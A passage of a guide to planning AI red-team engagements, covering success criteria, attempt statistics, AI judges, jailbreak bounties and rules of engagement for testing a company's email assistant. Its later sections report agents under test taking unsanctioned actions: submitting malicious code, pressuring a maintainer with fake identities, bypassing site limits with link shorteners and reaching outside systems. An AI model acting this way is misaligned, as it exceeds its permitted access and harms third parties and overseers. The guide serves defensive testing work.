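| What safeguards does it already have? | A filter on outside mail; approval for mail that leaves the company |
| Where is it in its life cycle? | In daily use |
| Is the aim to illustrate a few weaknesses, find a broad range of them, or assess a specific one? | Assess a specific one |
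| How did the company identify this weakness, and why does it come before others? | Two earlier engagements left out employees, and contracts are the costliest thing the assistant can reach |
| What level of risk is acceptable, and what counts as success? | To be fixed in writing before the first attack |
| Do the testers' resources match the real adversary's? | Yes: an ordinary staff account, knowledge of current deals, no administrator rights |
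| Could someone else reproduce the activity? | Yes, from the saved messages and settings |

The most useful question to ask a client may be whether the test should illustrate, explore or assess, though it is easy to skip. For Feffer and colleagues, showing that spelling errors can disrupt a model's output is an illustration, looking for biased behaviour is a broad exploration, and finding out whether the model will give a recipe for explosives is an assessment of one vulnerability. A client who expects an assessment will be disappointed if the test produces only an illustration, even a striking one.

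When a company has to explain why one weakness comes before others, it also has to write down what it passed over. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to identify significant risks that the team knowingly left untested, and that list is much easier to write if the company has already recorded its reasons. They hadn't tested their question bank on real engagements, and they proposed improving it with the people who would use it. It is best used as a checklist of things to discuss, since nobody has shown that teams who use it get better results.

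### Whether one objective is enough

SpecterOps builds an engagement around a single primary objective. A critic could reasonably object that a stolen database is one kind of harm, whereas the same chatbot can leak data, insult a customer, give dangerous medical advice and discriminate against applicants. Testing thoroughly for one of these harms leaves the others untested.

The Japanese guide seems to support the critic. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the risk scenarios must address all seven of its concerns. Feffer and colleagues write that specific instructions can bias testers towards problems somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's team sometimes explores new model abilities, such as persuasion, to find out what the harms might be, which it couldn't do if it had to state the harm first.

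But dividing 24 tester-days equally among seven concerns would leave less than three and a half days for each. The concerns also require different skills. Someone who can get a hidden instruction past a mail filter may not know whether an answer about allergies is dangerous, so a firm that accepts all seven concerns will either need a large team or test some of them badly. Two of the three vague goals above would also need different attackers and judges, even if they concerned the same product.

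The Japanese requirement applies to the list of scenarios, so it is less of a problem for SpecterOps than it first appears. The Japan AI Safety Institute has the team turn those scenarios into attacks, then prioritise them by the time and money available. If the team rules out a high-risk scenario for social or other reasons, the report should still include it. In the annex's example, the institute gave low priority to fairness and to high-risk use because the internal chatbot didn't need a high standard for either. A company can consider every kind of harm when it writes its scenarios and still choose one kind for the engagement.

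One engagement can cover several harms if they involve the same actor, access and judges. An employee who asks the email assistant for drafts and summaries might get abusive or false text, and one reviewer could check for both. Testing for theft by a colleague needs a different setup. Automation also makes it easier to cover some additional harms. Microsoft's PyRIT tool generates variations on prompts, sends them and scores the replies, and Bullwinkel and colleagues credit it with helping Microsoft's red team cover far more risks than manual testing could. The company could run a day of automated tests for toxic output alongside its main objective, as long as the report makes clear how shallow those tests were.

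A single objective makes least sense for a new, general-purpose product whose owner doesn't yet know what the worst harm is. SpecterOps's advice depends on the client being able to identify its most important question, and sometimes the client can't. The first engagement should then be a broad search, with a ranked list of scenarios as its stated deliverable. Testers can answer "Which five failures of this assistant should we investigate first?" in two weeks, and the company can act on the answer. An instruction to "test our assistant" has no such answer, even if the testers would spend their first few days in much the same way.

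Nobody has compared engagements that have one primary objective with otherwise similar ones that have several. SpecterOps relies on its own experience, and the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues varied how specific the instructions were, not how many questions the testers had to answer. The case for a single primary objective is still strong for a system like the email assistant, which has a fairly clear worst failure and a small budget. The company can make theft by an employee the primary objective and false summaries the secondary one. If the testers settle the theft question in eight days, they can start on the summaries. Otherwise, the report should list false summaries as untested.

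## Deciding in advance what counts as a finding and what a clean result shows

The company has agreed to test whether an employee can use a colleague's assistant to obtain a contract that the employee has no permission to open. Suppose a tester gets the assistant to reveal only the contract's price. The tester calls this a theft, and the head of IT, who would have to pay for the repair, calls it a near miss. They could also disagree about a message that fails 42 times and then works.

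These arguments are easier to settle before the first attack, when nobody knows which side the answer will favour. The company has to decide what counts as a successful attack, how many attempts the testers may make, and what success rate it could tolerate.

### What event counts

The company can define data theft by an event that leaves a record. For example, it could plant a contract with an invented price, renewal date and discount, and count an attack as successful if any of the three reaches the attacker's mailbox.

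Harmful text is harder to define, and researchers often don't define it themselves. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave none, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or relied on the software that scored the replies.

To test how much the choice of evaluator matters, researchers ran the same automated attack on two of Meta's Llama models and had eight common evaluators score the same 1,040 replies. On the 520 replies from Llama 3, one evaluator put the attack success rate at 1.9%, another put it at 7.7%, and a human reader put it at 5.0%. The first evaluator rated Llama 3 safer than the other model, the second rated it less safe, and the human found little difference between the two models.

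Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two questions: whether the model complied with the request, and whether its output could hurt anyone. In one example, a model asked for fake news writes a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. An evaluator that only looks for refusals counts this as a successful attack, but a person might decide the headline couldn't plausibly harm anyone. A written criterion should specify which question matters, and this can vary by subject. Wan and colleagues counted any compliance with requests for steps for weapons or hacking, even if the steps wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do harm.

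If the parties don't agree in advance on what counts as a finding, they can end up arguing about it in public afterwards. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs came from a different model and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the separate classifiers that guard the model and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. The hacker had used a much lower bar, counting useful answers on sensitive topics.

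The same month, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still reported no "universal jailbreak" of Claude Mythos, because it classed the case that had prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow, non-universal". The distinction may be reasonable, but Anthropic also sells the model, so an outsider should check whether the definition predates the incident. Anthropic has since acknowledged that no agreed framework exists for describing jailbreak severity, and has proposed one. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* describes a five-level scale based on how much capability an attacker gains, how broad the gain is, and how easy the jailbreak is to find and weaponize.

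### How many attempts the testers get

Suppose a message gets the contract out 2% of the time. Each try fails with probability 0.98, so 50 independent tries all fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of at least one success is about 64%. After 149 tries, that chance is 95%. A 2% success rate therefore leaves little protection against an employee who can send messages all afternoon.

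*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, points out that what a result measures depends on the number of attempts and the rule for stopping. An assistant that fails on 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts, and takes an average of 50 attempts to fail for the first time. If three firms each reported one of these figures, a director might think they had tested different products.

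Stopping at the first success also distorts the estimated rate, because dividing one by the number of tries gives a very high figure when an early attempt happens to work. With a true rate of 2%, these estimates average about 8%. Testers who want a rate should fix the number of attempts beforehand and make all of them, even after the contract has arrived. If the company only wants to know whether the theft is possible, they can stop once they have confirmed it.

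The agreement also has to define an attempt. If a tester rewords a request nine times in one conversation, that could count as one attempt or ten, and the success rate depends heavily on which count is used.

Another approach is to measure what success costs the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. A price is easier to compare with a real attacker's budget than a percentage, though the price will fall as attack tools improve.

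### What rate is tolerable, and how many failures would show it

If every attempt fails, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual way to express this uncertainty is to find the highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time. For n independent attempts, that is the rate p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When n is large, p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call p a 95% upper bound. A system with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below p.

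| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 53% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

A system that a persistent attacker would probably beat in 50 tries can still withstand 200 attempts during testing, a result that may look thorough in a report.

The company can use the same arithmetic in reverse to plan the test. Suppose it would accept a 10% chance that a determined employee gets the contract in 50 tries. The success rate per try could then be no more than about 0.21%, and the company would need about 1,400 clean attempts to support that claim. If the assistant locked an employee out after five refused requests, the company could tolerate a rate of about 2.1% per try, and 145 clean attempts would be enough. The lock may well be cheaper than the extra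 testing, and it would also protect the contracts.

The tolerable failure rate should depend on how much damage a failure does. An assistant that writes a clumsy summary 2% of the time is annoying, but a chatbot that approves a soup containing nuts for an allergic customer 2% of the time could kill someone. For the worst outcomes, the company may decide that one confirmed failure counts as a finding, whatever the rate.

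### Repeating an attack is different from trying a new one

Testers could send 1,400 messages in an afternoon with a short script, but the bound covers only the attacks they tried. Suppose they write ten emails and send each one 20 times without success. The 1.5% bound for 200 attempts applies to the average success rate of those ten emails. One of them could still work about 14% of the time for an attacker who happened to choose it, since an email with that success rate has a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

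The test provides even less evidence about an eleventh email, because for that question the testers have ten data points instead of 200. Even if they had drawn the ten emails at random from all those an attacker might send, and none of the ten could ever work, up to 26% of the rest might still work. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) But the testers wrote the emails themselves instead of drawing them at random, and a real attacker will look for one they didn't think of.

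Testers still need to repeat each attack, because one that works one time in 20 can easily fail on a single try. But after a reasonable number of tries, they will usually learn more by writing a different attack. A report should give the number of distinct attacks, the number of tries for each, and the total number of tries. It should also identify the model version, because the results may not hold for the next version.

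### Who or what judges the output

A mailbox search is enough to find the planted contract, but identifying abusive text or bad advice requires reading the replies. Testers with thousands of replies usually have an AI model read them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares AI judges with human labels on 6,642 replies to attacks on four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer. Average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 kinds of request, out of 100, that the judges handled best.

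These replies were harder than usual to judge because people labelled only those that another AI judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human considered successful attacks. An AI judge can therefore agree with people on most replies and still be unreliable on the ones that determine the result.

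AI judges may do better with agents, perhaps because a forbidden action is easier to recognise than a harmful paragraph. *SIRAJ* (2025), which describes an automated red-teaming tool for agents, reports that a judge that reviewed the agent's actions agreed with human labels in 94 of 100 test cases. That figure counts missed attacks and false alarms together, though the two errors have very different effects.

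False alarms add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never does anything harmful has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 100 tries. Some attacks generate thousands of replies and stop at the first one a judge flags, so a single mistake by the judge can make them appear successful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports one comparison in which an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at one.

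A clean result looks stronger than it is when the judge misses successful attacks. One widely used classifier in the experiment by Wan and colleagues missed 21 of the 48 successful attacks, so it caught about 56%. If a judge with that detection rate reports no successes in 200 attempts, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

A cut-off can change the result too. Wan and colleagues had an AI judge score replies from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or more counted as harmful but 1.3% when only a 5 did. Testers who choose the cut-off after seeing the scores can therefore choose which success rate to report.

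Some of what these studies call error is disagreement about the definition of harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful. A judge built to detect real danger would disagree with some of their labels even if it worked perfectly. In the other experiment, the first author did all the human labelling and couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false.

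Wan and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge against a small sample of human labels and reporting its prompt, model version and cut-off. The company could have the head chef label 100 of the menu chatbot's answers about nuts, including all the borderline ones, before using a model to judge the rest. The company should also ask the testers for the complete log of prompts and replies. CSET notes that a summary figure limits what anyone can verify afterwards, whereas a full log lets the company rescore the replies if its first definition is poor.

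### Judging flaws against a model's documentation

At the DEF CON contest in August 2024, hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges had to use the model card to decide whether each submission counted as a flaw. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and submitted 200 flaw reports. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

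A flaw had to contradict the model card, be important, and be supported by evidence. The card gave the judges a way to assess a model that has no single correct behaviour. Every language model gives some wrong answers, so a wrong answer counted as a flaw only if the documentation implied that the model would handle such questions well.

The documentation therefore had to be specific, and sometimes it wasn't. It claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model. One participant, a policy researcher, took this to include legal advice and showed that the model readily gave it, sometimes with invented content. The organisers then changed the documentation to exclude legal advice. The result was useful, but it also shows a weakness of the method, because a developer can stop a flaw from counting by claiming less in the documentation. The company would have to judge the email assistant's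 failures against what staff actually use it for, as well as what the manual says.

Most participants were used to conventional security, where one working break-in is enough to count as a finding. They submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer, and the judges rejected many of these because one bad answer didn't establish a systematic failure. During the first day, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 prize for evidence of a general problem. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges had stopped paying the smaller prize by the end of the day. A security engineer who had relied on jailbreaks was frustrated by both the original rule and the change, but later demonstrated broader failures and earned $2,350 in total.

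McGregor and colleagues recommend focusing mainly on finding systematic failures while giving limited recognition to single examples. A company can adopt this by listing the two separately in its report. A message that extracts the contract once in 200 tries would be listed as a single example, and a type of message that regularly extracts it would be listed as a systematic failure.

Judging the reports took a lot of work because each one was a small scientific argument. The judges checked the simplest requirements first and sent most reports back at that stage. They needed legal experts for some submissions, and they had no tool that let participants label the model's outputs by hand, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable thing to add. While processing reports, they discovered that they had connected OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they intended. When the filter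 detected a harmful request, it instructed the model to refuse but didn't guarantee a refusal, so some of the jailbreaks reflected the set-up as much as the model.

### A bounty with the win condition fixed beforehand

Anthropic's bounty programme for its constitutional classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, had a much narrower criterion. It concerned *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon, so an occasional answer would be much less useful.

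Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an AI grader scored it at least half as high as the average answer from a model without safeguards. The top prize was $15,000. About 183 of the 405 people Anthropic invited were active, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions.

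That failure is informative because the criterion was so specific. Readers know what the participants were trying to do, roughly how long they spent, and how close they came. Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail threshold. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. The questions varied in difficulty. Over 30 reports answered the easiest and only four answered the hardest, so a different set of ten could have produced a different result.

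One report did appear to meet the win condition. Anthropic investigated and found that a mistake in how it had deployed the system let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading more than the safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues thought the answers in them were less useful than the scores implied. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A filter that refused everything would have passed the test, so the criterion for a safeguard needs a limit on how much legitimate use it may block.

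Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Publishing the partial results addresses some of this objection, but a headline of "no universal jailbreak" leaves them out. The right threshold depends on the threat model. For the email assistant, one leaked contract is enough to count as a finding.

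Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page accompanying the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. It had announced separate prizes for passing every question and for doing so with a universal method, so it could recognise both without arguing about which counted. The success was as informative as the earlier failure because Anthropic had left the classifiers unchanged all week and knew exactly which version had been broken. A grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, which gave them an advantage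 over real attackers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The final system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. No one got it to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. This time the researchers also counted attacks that got answers to more than five questions, and found one.

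An earlier version in the same paper shows why the 3/n bound doesn't work for a contest like this. That version withstood 569,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, which would put the upper bound at about one in 190,000. Experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty attempts came from a limited group of people building on their own earlier ideas, so they weren't a random sample of what a different group might try.

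Other developers use similar rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

### A written criterion for the contract theft

The company's own criterion can fit on one page. This invented version assumes the assistant now locks out an employee after five refused requests.

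| Choice | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Event | The planted contract's price, renewal date or discount reaches the attacker's mailbox |
| Reported separately | The assistant reveals that the contract exists, or its file name |
| Doesn't count | The contract arrives because someone set up the test mailbox with the wrong permissions; testers report the fault and repeat the attempt |
| Attempts | 30 different messages, five tries each, in a new conversation every time |
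| Judge | A search of the mailbox, then a person who checks every match and reads a sample of the other replies |
| Tolerable rate | 2% on average across the 30 messages; any message that works twice is a finding whatever the average |
| If the attack succeeds | The head of IT turns off access to attachments until the assistant checks permissions |
| If every attempt fails | The report gives the 2% bound, lists the 30 messages and names the model version |

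Someone should read a sample of the apparent failures because a search for "$48,200" would miss a reply that spelled the price out in words. If the sample includes such a reply, the testers can correct the search and rerun it on the whole log. Changing what counts as a finding is more serious. If the company decides halfway through that a leaked file name should count after all, the report should give the results under both definitions and the date of the change.

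## Setting boundaries, access and stop conditions

The company has a question about theft by an employee, as well as a page that defines success. The testers still need to know whether they can attack the assistant that staff use every day, whether they can read its standing instructions, and what to do if they find a real contract. The rules of engagement settle these points, and each choice affects what the company can conclude from the result.

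### Model alone or whole system

Testers can send prompts straight to the language model behind the assistant, or they can attack the whole product, including its mail filter, permissions and sending function. Testing the model alone is quicker, and it makes sense if the company is deciding which of two models to rent.

But testing the model alone can overstate or understate the risk. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are secure individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. The model might follow a colleague's hidden instruction one time in five while a permission check stops every contract. Or the model might refuse every request for a confidential file while the assistant's search function shows the file's contents in a preview. The company has to test the whole assistant because its objective concerns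 a contract reaching a mailbox. If some messages work, the testers can send them to the model alone to help find the fault.

### Live, staging or development

The live system is the one staff use. A staging system is a copy for final checks before release, and a development system is the one programmers are still changing. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that test traffic can slow a live service and trigger its defences. If the system learns from what users type, hostile text can also degrade it, so the parties should discuss beforehand how fully they could restore it. Similarly, if an assistant remembers earlier conversations, a planted instruction could still be there after the testers leave.

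Staging avoids most of this harm, but its results may differ from those on the live system. For the contract theft, permissions are the biggest worry. If every test account has access to everything, the theft could succeed for a reason that doesn't exist in the live system. The assistant may also find a planted contract more easily among 40 files than among 400,000. The company should compare the two systems and list the differences in the report.

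The team can choose a different environment for each attack scenario. The company could make all 150 attempts in staging, then repeat the successful messages between two live accounts whose owners have consented. If those messages fail on the live system, the company should find out why before concluding that the system resists the attack.

Testing can also flood security logs, so the Japanese guide suggests asking the owner to suppress some alerts or lift some protections temporarily. That's reasonable when testing whether the assistant leaks contracts, but the test then can't show whether security staff would notice. The rules should list every such change, who makes it and when that person must reverse it.

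### An outsider's or an insider's knowledge

In a *black-box* test, the testers start with no inside information about the system. In a *white-box* test, they know its internal design, and in a *grey-box* test they know part of it. The black-box approach is closest to an outside attacker's position, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute, while white-box testers can tailor their attacks to the system's instructions and defences.

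A real employee could experiment for months, but the testers have 24 tester-days. Showing them the standing instructions on the first day partly makes up for the difference. A successful attack then shows what a well-informed attacker could do, which may be more than an ordinary employee could manage. If the testers fail, the result is more reassuring than it would be in a black-box test, because their ignorance of the design can't explain the failure.

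The company could ask for 15 of the 30 messages before the testers see the standing instructions and the other 15 afterwards, and report the two groups separately. Each group's result would be less precise. If all 75 attempts in a group fail, the upper bound on its success rate is about 3.9%, compared with 2% if all 150 fail.

The rules also need to specify where an attack can come from. The guide's examples of *access points* are the internet, the offices of the company or its contractors, and the data centre. A former employee at home may know a great deal about the assistant but have no account, while a temporary worker may have an account but know nothing about the assistant. For the contract theft, the testers use an ordinary staff account in the office. If an access point is too difficult or risky to attack, the guide allows a simulation or a paper review. The report should label results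 from either method, because nobody attacked the real system.

### How far to carry an attack

The Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to decide in advance how firmly they will confirm an attack. They can show that it is possible, give evidence that it is likely to work, or carry it through. This is how that might look for the payroll helper:

| Confirmation | What the testers do | What the report can claim |
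|---|---|---|
| Possible | Read the settings and find that the helper accepts bank-detail changes from any staff login | Nothing in the settings would prevent the fraud |
| Evidence | Get the helper to prepare a false change, then stop before the clerk sees it | An employee can fool the helper, but the clerk might still catch the change |
| Carried through | Let the clerk process the change on the copy of the payroll system, and check where the test payment goes | The fraud can get past both the helper and the clerk |

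The company's objective includes the clerk's check, so only the last row answers it.

Sometimes it's enough to check whether a component's version has a known flaw. The guide suggests doing only this when licences or the load on the system rule out further testing.

Planted contracts and copied payroll records let testers complete most attacks without hurting anyone. Testers should stop earlier if the last step would cause the damage, such as crashing a service that other people share. Each finding should state how far the testers went, since "vulnerable to payroll fraud" could describe any row in the table.

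### When a supplier controls the most important part

The company rents the model behind its email assistant and bought the software that includes the payroll helper. With commercial services, testers are basically limited to black-box methods, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. They may get few logs and no information about the supplier's own safeguards. They also struggle to check whether the model leaks personal information from its training data, because they don't know what the data contained. If the licence limits the number of queries, they must avoid flooding the service or sending a single query heavy enough to exhaust it.

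The supplier's terms may not allow the attack. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security researchers. A supplier that sees 150 hostile messages might suspend the account, and the whole company could lose its assistant. The company should get the supplier's written permission, use a separate account for the test, and ask for logs and the results of any earlier red teaming.

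If the payroll supplier refuses permission and offers no test copy, the company can't run its payroll test as planned. It could review the settings on paper, or give the clerk false changes that a person has prepared. Neither would show whether an employee can trick the helper. Until the supplier provides evidence, the company may prefer to stop the helper from changing bank details.

The report should record a gap like this next to the main result. The entry should name the component, the term or refusal that prevented the test, what the testers did instead, and who could still do the test. For the email assistant, it might read: "The supplier's terms forbid attacks on its servers. We sent messages to the model and read its replies, but had no access to the supplier's logs or filter. Only the supplier can test the filter separately." A reader needs to know this even if all 150 messages failed,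 because the supplier's filter may have stopped them, and the supplier might change it without telling its customers.

### What the host and the red team owe each other

Sinha and colleagues, who work mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, divide the duties like this:

| Host organisation | Red team |
|---|---|
| Defines the scope, the desired outcomes, the threats and their priority, and what the team must deliver | Contributes its experience, puts the host's goals first, and follows the rules and threat model |
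| Gives good-faith testers reasonable legal protection | Tests in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
| Sets a policy for disclosing flaws, and allows publication after a grace period | Communicates flaws according to that policy |
| Establishes who will coordinate disclosure with other affected parties, and keeps the team informed | Coordinates disclosure if that is its job, and otherwise considers asking about progress |

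Disclosure matters because a flaw may affect people who have no part in the engagement. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability, and Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. If the company finds a flaw in its rented model, the supplier's other customers probably have it too. A testing firm that wants to publish its findings should agree on this with the client before signing, since many clients will want to keep the report private.

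The host and the testing firm should also agree on how to protect the testers. For engagements that cover psychological harms, Sinha and colleagues recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing material and offering them recovery services.

### A serious flaw outside the scope

Suppose a tester is looking for the planted contract and notices that the assistant can also open the salary database, which is out of scope. The tester should stop, save just enough evidence for someone else to find the fault, and call the company's contact immediately. Opening the records to see how bad the problem is would exceed the tester's authority and expose employees' pay.

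The company can then fix the flaw, commission another test or extend the scope. An extension needs the usual approval and should specify which planned work the team will drop, because the number of tester-days hasn't changed. The report should list the flaw separately so that it doesn't affect the success rate for contract theft.

Minor flaws outside the scope are also worth recording. The Japan AI Safety Institute gives the example of a flaw that reveals a system's inner workings. It may cause no immediate damage, but it could help an attacker prepare a more effective attack.

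If the flaw is in the supplier's product, the person responsible for disclosure should tell the supplier. The supplier may not be able to fix it quickly, because many well-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues say these weaknesses may need longer disclosure periods and coordination among more parties. In the meantime, the company can limit what the assistant can open or send.

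### When to stop and who can restart

Before testing starts, the Japan AI Safety Institute wants the parties to agree on how much damage the test could do, when to stop or continue, and how to repair any damage. The company can use any existing procedure for security incidents. For the email assistant, the company might require the testers to stop if a real contract reaches a test mailbox, if any message leaves the company, or if staff report that their mail has slowed down. The rules should also specify who can restart the test and what that person has to check first. Otherwise, a false alarm on a Friday afternoon could delay the team by several days.

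A real attack might happen during the test. Security staff expecting hostile messages could mistake it for part of the exercise, or miss it if the company has suppressed alerts. The testers should give the security lead a list of their accounts and working hours, and a phone number that someone will answer.

### Boundaries for the agent itself

Rules for the testers aren't enough, because an agent under test can act too. A successful attack on the email assistant could make it write to a real customer even if every tester followed the rules.

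*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a July 2026 test of seven models, made up of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

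The conditions were unusual, so the ten runs out of 122 give little idea of how often an office assistant would do something similar. UK AISI had switched off safeguards against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable without going beyond the intended task.

Some of the other causes could easily occur in a company's test. UK AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, but general security monitoring didn't raise the alarm until July 28, because UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. Open internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

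The scope for testing an agent should give a reason for each outside connection and name someone to monitor the agent during the test. If the agent has a task, someone should first check that the agent can complete it by the intended route. The team should also remove anything left from earlier attempts. In the UK AISI test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If attempts can influence each other like this, the company can't treat them as independent when it calculates an upper bound.

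It's worth telling the agent what is off limits, but the company shouldn't rely on these instructions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) stresses that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

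A test environment may be less isolated than everyone thinks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the partner. A scope should make one person responsible for trying to reach an outside address from the test environment before the first run, and should require a record of which runs had internet access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that had been online, including a January run that contained the fourth incident.

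An agent can also cause problems on websites without a serious break-in. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, but it has cut live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

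These cases suggest that a list of approved websites isn't enough. A scope should also specify what the agent may do on each one, such as read pages, submit forms or make payments. The link-shortening cases are a reason to enforce the limits in the network as well as in the agent's own tools. Blocking web access altogether is safer but can make a test less realistic. If the email assistant needs to look up suppliers, the company could give it copies of a few web pages instead.

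An automatic stop can limit the damage if another boundary fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company with the email assistant can use a simpler stop, a test mail server that delivers only to the six test mailboxes and ends the run if the assistant tries to write to anyone else. The log would still show the attempted message, so the testers would keep the finding.

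### What a signed scope should contain

The company can divide these items between the statement of work and the rules of engagement, but each side should sign both documents before the first attack.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Objective | The question, the success criterion, the number of attempts and the tolerable rate |
| Target | Each system and component, with the model version and standing instructions |
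| Exclusions | What the team won't test, why, and who agreed to leave it out |
| Attacker | The person the testers imitate, what that person knows, and the permitted access points |
| Environment | Live, staging or development; known differences from the live system; any defences the owner will switch off |
| Methods | What testers may and may not do, including limits on the number of queries |
| Confirmation | How far to carry each attack |
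| Suppliers | Written permissions, relevant terms, and components that remain out of reach |
| Agent's limits | Permitted destinations and actions, how the environment enforces them, and who monitors each run |
| Data | Which planted records the testers will use, and how they will handle and delete any real data they see |
| Time | Start and end dates, permitted hours and tester-days |
| Stopping | Stop conditions, emergency contacts, and who can restart the test |
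| Unexpected flaws | Whom to tell, how quickly, and who coordinates disclosure |
| Records | Which prompts, replies, actions and settings to keep, and who will receive the testers' report |
| Changes | Who can approve a change to the scope, and where the team will record it |
| Authority | Signatures from people entitled to permit attacks on every system in scope, and the legal protection the testers have |

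## What a ranking by business impact misses and how much open-ended testing to keep

The email assistant got a red team engagement because its failure would cost the company a lot of money. The company also uses an AI tool that sorts job applications and passes the best ones to HR. If the tool turns away good applicants, the company hires someone else and hardly notices, so the tool will probably never reach the top of the ranking. The ranking also can't include a risk nobody has thought of, and the people who draw it up may have reasons to leave some risks out.

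### Harm that falls on other people

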